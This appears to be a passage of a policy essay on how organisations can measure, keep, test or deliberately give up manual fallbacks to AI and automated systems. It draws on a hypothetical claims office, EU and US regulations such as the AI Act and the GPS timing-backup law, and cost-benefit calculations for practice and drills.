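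Testing also takes time and can do harm. If all ten of the original office's staff spend half a day on it twice a year, that takes ten of their roughly 2,500 working days a year, or 0.4%. Testing with past claims puts no claimant at risk, but it doesn't test the telephone line to the bank. To test the line, the office could send 20 real claims through the whole manual process one morning, with the software ready to take over. Where even a small live test could injure someone, as it sometimes could in a hospital, managers will have to use simulations and accept a less certain answer.

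A harder problem is that no baseline can be measured once every doctor uses AI in every examination. Clinics that have not yet introduced AI can still record unaided performance and keep the test cases for others to use later. A washout period helps only with the later measurement, and doctors' performance may change again when they return to AI. An office that has already lost its baseline can still measure its fallback capacity. The original office would leave 40 urgent claims a day unprocessed whether its staff once processed 1,000 a day or 70. It needs the old figure only to find out whether the software caused the decline.

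Ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a system is near a tipping point, such as larger fluctuations and slower recovery from small shocks. Nobody seems to have shown that these signs work for lost skills, so they are not yet a substitute for testing. They require long records with frequent measurements, and a regulator that surveys banks once a year will have only ten data points after a decade. Ordinary output may also stay steady while skills decline, because the software produces it. Managers could still time how long staff take to reach a steady pace each time they practise without the software. An increase from an hour one year to a day the next would justify investigating, whether or not the theory of tipping points applies to skills.

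### Whether the indicators predict what happens in an outage

None of these indicators appears to have been validated against a real outage. Validating one would mean measuring an organisation's fallback beforehand, predicting how much work it could do, and comparing the prediction with what staff managed when the system failed. Detection rates predict later cancers, which makes them good measures of care but does not show how a clinic would cope without its software.

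Two of the indicators have indirect support. Recent practice predicted how precisely Haslbeck and Hörmann's pilots flew in a simulator, and PwC thought the Irish health services that still used paper every day were the best prepared for the cyberattack. Both findings fit the idea that the number of days since last unaided performance matters. The British air traffic failure supports counting equipment. Before the system failed, a manager could have timed staff and counted terminals to work out how many flight plans they could enter in an hour. But the calculation here uses the rate that the review reported afterwards, so it isn't a successful prediction.

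Offices that share the same software could test their measure of fallback capacity against a real outage. Suppose 20 offices each measure their fallback capacity every year, and the software then fails everywhere for a day. If the offices with higher scores complete more claims that day, the measure has some value. With only 20 offices, chance could explain any correlation below about 0.44, so they might have to combine data from several outages. They would also have to agree in advance to count the claims that staff complete by hand, because nobody is likely to think of it during an outage.

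## Duties to keep, test or restore an alternative

An office that finds its fallback too small usually has no legal duty to improve it. Some laws require organisations to keep, practise or test part of an alternative, but lawmakers mostly wrote them for other reasons, such as protecting people who pay in cash or making banks less dependent on one supplier.

### What existing duties require

| Duty | Example | Who owes it | Who checks | Could they comply if nobody could do the work by hand? |
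| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a route open | Norway's right to pay in cash | Staffed shops | Consumer regulator | No, but they need to handle only ordinary demand |
| Keep a route open | Human review under EU data protection law | Organisations that let software make important decisions alone | Data protection authorities | Possibly, if the reviewer relies on the same software |
| Practise | US simulator training in manual flying | Airlines | FAA | No |
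| Test | British operational-resilience rules | Banks and other large financial firms | Financial regulators | Yes, by switching to a second computer system |
| Plan an exit | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | Financial regulators | Yes, by planning to change supplier |
| Disclose dependence | The same Act's register of computing contracts | Financial firms | Financial regulators | Yes |
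| Restore or replace | 2018 US law on a backup for satellite timing | Secretary of Transportation | Congress | Yes, because the backup would also be automatic |

Since October 2024, a stricter Norwegian law has required most staffed shops to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. It exempts vending machines and unstaffed shops, so a shop can avoid this duty by replacing its staff with machines.

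Two EU laws that let people ask for a human also don't specify how many people an organisation must be able to serve this way. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people ask for human intervention in certain decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Since June 2026, EU customers buying financial services online have also had a right to ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. If ten of the claims office's 1,000 daily claimants ask for a person, its four capable clerks can easily help them, but they can't help everyone who asks if all 1,000 do so during an outage.

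Since March 2019, US airlines have had to make their pilots practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France flight 447 faced. For ordinary flights, the FAA only recommends manual flying, in safety alerts from 2013 and 2017. Park and colleagues describe these alerts as "effectively implementing a mandatory practice policy", but an airline can ignore them without breaking a rule.

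Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU financial firms to have a tested exit plan for any outside computing service that supports a critical function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Firms can plan to bring the work in-house or move it to another supplier. An insurer could therefore comply by planning to move its claims software to a new supplier, even if nobody on its staff could assess a claim.

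Since March 2025, British banks have had to be able to keep disruption within limits they set themselves. Their boards must approve a written self-assessment, which regulators can ask to see.

### A power to stop is not an ability to continue

The EU's AI Act gives people control over a high-risk system without requiring them to be able to replace it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and stop it "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty applies before December 2027. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers postponed them partly so that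 companies would first have technical standards to follow.

Article 14 covers oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", so it does not cover what happens after somebody presses the stop button. The claims office's software would then be in a safe state, but 940 claims a day would go unprocessed.

Even rejecting single decisions takes capacity, because someone has to redo each rejected claim. The four clerks can process 60 claims a day if they do nothing else. If the software started getting 200 claims a day wrong and reviewers spotted every one, the reviewers would have to leave 140 claimants a day waiting or approve payments they knew to be wrong.

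The power to stop an activity works best when stopping it returns things to normal. The US armed forces sometimes jam GPS during tests, and air traffic controllers can ask them to stop if the jamming endangers aircraft. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, controllers did this in 71 of nearly 780 tests between January 2017 and March 2022. Pilots get their usual signal back when the jamming stops, but an office that stops using its only working method has no other way to do its work.

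Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that people can do a task without the system in its rule on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which they could hardly do without making the comparison themselves. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

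IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". The Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. That awareness could make overseers less complacent, but it would not teach them to process a claim themselves.

### The backup for satellite timing

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, and telephone networks and electricity grids use their signals to keep time. The US *National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018* ordered the Secretary of Transportation to establish, maintain and operate a land-based backup for these signals, if Congress provided the money. The Secretary had 180 days, until June 2019, to set requirements for buying the system.

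The department tested 11 technologies and found that none could back up GPS for every user. In January 2021 it published what GAO calls a roadmap to developing an implementation plan. Its officials told GAO that they had acted on every federal requirement on the subject, but the country still has no GPS backup.

The department then asked Congress to repeal the law. It argued that no single system could meet everyone's needs, and that paying for one would be inefficient and unfair to competitors. GPS World's *$17M proposed for DOT resilient PNT initiatives* quotes Greg Winfree, a former senior official at the department, who replied that the law requires at least one backup and does not limit the department to one. Congress did not repeal the law. The RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) says the foundation understands that every president's budget since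 2018 has asked for repeal.

A lack of money partly explains the failure. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for a backup, says that no administration has asked for funds to carry out the law and that all the money from Congress has gone to studies and trials. Department officials told GAO that their main obstacle was a lack of resources, but that they had not sought more until recently. When they did, for 2022, Congress directed more to this work than they had requested. The increase did not last, and White House budget figures (2026) show $6 million for positioning, navigation and timing at the department's research and technology office in 2025 and an estimated $5 million in each of the next two years. The FAA, another part of the department, has its own funding for such work.

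Officials also disagreed about who should do the work and whether it was worth doing. A 2004 presidential directive had already required two departments to develop a GPS backup. They twice announced plans but built nothing, and GAO found in 2013 that they had not agreed on their roles. The 2018 law gave the job to only one of them, and officials at the other, Homeland Security, told GAO that this had complicated coordination. A new directive dropped the 2004 requirement in 2021.

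The objection that a GPS backup costs too much has some support, but less for a backup that provides only timing, which is all the 2018 law calls for. GPS World reports that a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security found that a full duplicate of GPS was not worth the cost, but that some timing-only backups were worth it or close to it.

Congress was a weak enforcer of the duty because meeting it required money that Congress itself had to provide. Congress has since made the duty easier to meet. The words "land based" no longer appear in the law, according to CustomsMobile's *Alternative timing system*, a copy checked in July 2026, so a satellite system might now qualify. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee was still questioning witnesses in June 2026 about what should complement GPS.

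### When a fallback is worth its cost

A fallback is worth keeping if

*C* < *p* × *L*,

where *C* is its yearly cost, *p* is the chance of needing it in a given year, and *L* is the loss it would then prevent.

Suppose the claims office could keep seven clerks able to process 15 claims a day each by giving each of them half a day's practice a month. This would take 42 working days a year and, at £150 a day, cost £6,300. In an outage, the seven could process 105 claims a day, enough for all 100 urgent ones. At present only four clerks could do this, so 40 urgent claims a day would go unpaid. Suppose each of those costs the office £50 in complaints and extra work, and costs the claimant £500 in missed medicines or borrowing.

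A five-day outage leaves 200 urgent claims unpaid and costs the office £10,000. With one such outage every five years, practice saves the office £2,000 a year, less than the £6,300 that practice costs. If the office also counts the claimants' losses, the outage costs £110,000 and practice saves £22,000 a year, more than three times its cost.

The time it takes to restore an alternative matters when the automated system doesn't come back quickly. If the software's supplier closes, the office might need 60 working days to install a replacement but only 40 to train more clerks. The shortage would then last 40 working days, until the clerks were trained, and 1,600 urgent claims would go unpaid.

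| Event | Urgent claims unpaid | Office's loss | Everyone's loss | Practice pays for the office if this happens at least every | Practice pays for everyone if this happens at least every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-day outage | 200 | £10,000 | £110,000 | 1.6 years | 17 years |
| Supplier closes | 1,600 | £80,000 | £880,000 | 13 years | 140 years |

If an outage happens every five years and a supplier closes every 50, the combined benefit of practice is £3,600 a year to the office and £39,600 a year to everyone. A manager who looked only at the office's accounts would correctly calculate that practice costs the office more than it saves, and would cancel it.

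The calculation leaves out some benefits. A capable office can also abandon software that makes bad decisions and bargain harder over the price. The table probably understates the harm of the long shortage, because someone who waits two months for medicine loses more than someone who waits two days.

A regulator could make the office pay claimants £500 for each urgent claim it misses, which would give the office a reason to keep the clerks in practice. This is simpler than telling it how to train people. But compensation does little for harm that money can't repair, and a firm that fails may be unable to pay. A direct duty makes more sense in those cases.

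Private GPS users seem to underinvest in backups. GAO reports that users could pay thousands of dollars in fees for a backup, and that many transport operators consider interference unlikely because they have never experienced it. Department officials doubted that private firms would invest before a major disruption. An advisory board added that low demand may keep backups expensive, which discourages buyers.

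The yearly chance of a failure is often the hardest number to find. The Department of Transportation identified 196 possible cases of GPS interference between January 2020 and May 2022 and attributed 21 of them to interference. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that this classification was often wrong. One part-time employee had designed the process and was the only person who knew how it worked. The records are also of little use for estimating the chance of a long national failure, which is the main reason to have a backup.

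When nobody knows *p*, managers can instead work out how high it must be for practice to pay for itself. If that is once in 140 years, they don't need to know whether their supplier will close once in 30 years or once in 80, because practice is worthwhile in either case.

### A fixed share of work without AI

Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, for example by having one AI-free day a week. In their simulations with a highly capable AI, this raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305 on a scale where 1 is full competence. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but their claim elsewhere that the policy preserves most human capability is wrong, because the simulated people start at about 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of their skill. Only doing 40% of tasks without AI, which gives a result of 0.528, passes the 0.5 threshold they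 treat as resilient.

Working by hand one day in five is also very different from doing one task in five by hand when manual work is slower. Each clerk at the claims office processes 100 claims a day with the software, compared with 20 by hand at the old rate.

| Policy | Staff needed for 1,000 claims a day | Extra cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No work by hand | 10 | None |
| One day in five by hand | 12 | £75,000 |
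| One claim in five by hand | 18 | £300,000 |

Park and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about 20% on AI-free days, but here it falls by 80%. Both versions cost more than the £39,600 a year that a fallback for urgent claims is worth to everyone, while half a day's practice a month costs £6,300. Half a day a month might not keep the clerks fast enough, but the office could test them to find out.

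A single percentage for every job also doesn't account for differences in how fast skills fade. At the forgetting rates Park and colleagues estimated, a person without practice loses 10% of a skill in about five weeks for colonoscopy and in more than four years for piloting. Both estimates are weak, but a rule that suited one of these jobs would probably be badly wrong for the other. Regulators would do better to require a result, such as 100 urgent claims a day, and let the office work out how much practice that takes.

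### Regular drills

Drills are better at detecting a loss of capability than at preventing it. Two half-day drills a year take up 0.4% of working time. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, having no AI for 5% of the time raises final capability only from about 0.13 to 0.16, so drills this infrequent would have little effect. Real drills may do better because a trainer can choose hard cases and correct mistakes, and the model includes neither.

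Drills can also uncover problems that individual practice rarely does, such as missing forms, expired passwords or a bank that no longer accepts payments by telephone. An office could therefore combine short, frequent practice for the clerks with a yearly drill of the whole process. A duty to hold drills should include a duty to fix the problems they find, because otherwise an office could fail the same drill every year and remain compliant.

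### Limits on AI accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal is more drastic: a temporary ban on personalised AI advice, then a permanent cap on its accuracy.

This looks like a very poor way to protect a fallback. If a cap raised the claims software's error rate from 2% to 4%, the office would make 5,000 more errors a year on its 250,000 claims. Even if the cap kept every clerk fully skilled, it would prevent an average of only 72 unpaid urgent claims a year, counting both outages and supplier closures. An unpaid urgent claim would have to be about 70 times as harmful as an ordinary error for the cap to be worthwhile. Half a day's practice a month could achieve the same thing.

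The cap is meant to address a larger problem, the loss of knowledge across a whole society, and a regulator who was sure of that danger might accept the errors. But a cap would be hard to enforce on anyone who can run their own copy of an AI model. MIT's summary of the model behind the cap also mentions gentler measures, such as good public forums, professional networks and open repositories. These make shared knowledge less likely to collapse, and they don't make anyone's advice worse. Limits for learners alone would also have fewer drawbacks. The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues suggests that giving students hints instead of answers can prevent most of the harm to learning.

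### Practice that could harm patients or customers

Compulsory unaided work can mean giving someone worse service on purpose. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 25% without it. If they do one examination in five unaided, then in about ten of every 1,000 patients they will miss adenomas they would have found with the software. Those ten patients bear the risk, probably without having been asked, so that others may be safer in a future outage.

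However, the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with the software than without it, so practising without it would probably have done their patients little harm. The objection is strongest where the software clearly improves results and nobody can correct a mistake later.

Simulators let people practise working without automation without harming anyone. They also let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to stage in real life, which is why airlines use them for lost airspeed readings. Their weakness is a lack of realism, which they share with recorded colonoscopy clips.

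In double reading, a person does the work first, without seeing the software's answer, and the software then checks it. A clerk could decide a claim by hand and compare the result with the software's before anyone is paid. The claimant gets the benefit of both, and the office gets a record of how well the clerk works unaided. A clerk who sees the software's answer first practises agreeing with it instead of deciding claims. People may also try less hard if they know the software will catch their mistakes, so the office would still need to test clerks occasionally without the software's check.

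Double reading is harder in colonoscopy, where the picture keeps moving. A colleague could watch the software's marks on a second screen and speak up before the doctor moves on, but the clinic would have to pay for the colleague's time.

Rotation limits how many people work unaided at once. The claims office needs seven capable clerks, not ten, and could have one of them work by hand each day. It should avoid relying on a single expert, which AccComp did. Managers could reserve the easiest or least urgent claims for this work, which protects claimants but leaves the clerks unprepared for difficult claims. Clerks could practise those on past claims with known answers.

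With these methods available, it is hard to justify a rule that forces professionals to treat patients without a tool that clearly helps them, but much easier to defend one that requires professionals to stay able to work without it.

### Letting an alternative go

An organisation is right to give up an alternative when keeping it costs more than the losses it would prevent, including other people's losses. Giving it up can also be right when staff could restore the alternative before anyone suffered serious harm, when the organisation can safely stop the task, or when people would do the task too badly to be useful, as NATS expected if staff had to type in large numbers of flight plans.

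An organisation can also give up the skill but keep the means of relearning it. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which speed up relearning in their model. Keeping a manual and a set of worked examples costs far less than keeping a team in practice.

A deliberate decision should leave a record that a later manager can check. The claims office's might look like this.

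| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What the office is giving up | Manual processing of 60 claims a day |
| What it saves | The cost of training, forms and a telephone line to the bank |
| Which failures it considered | A five-day outage every five years, a supplier closing every 50 |
| Who would bear the losses | Mostly claimants, whose representatives the office consulted |
| What it will do in an outage | Pay a fixed advance to anyone with an urgent claim |
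| Restoration time | 40 working days, from a trial with two new clerks |
| What it is keeping | The manual, 200 past claims with answers, and an agreement with a retired trainer |
| When to reconsider | Every two years, or if the trainer or supplier changes |
| Who decided | A named manager, with the date |

The fixed advance may be the most useful entry. It would overpay some people and underpay others, but staff could pay it without knowing how to assess a claim, if they could send money without the software.

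Restoration time is the entry most likely to go out of date. If the retired trainer dies and new clerks then need 100 days to learn the work instead of 40, the office will get replacement software first, after 60 days. A supplier's closure would then leave 2,400 urgent claims unpaid instead of 1,600, unless the advances worked, and the office would need to review its case for giving up the clerks.
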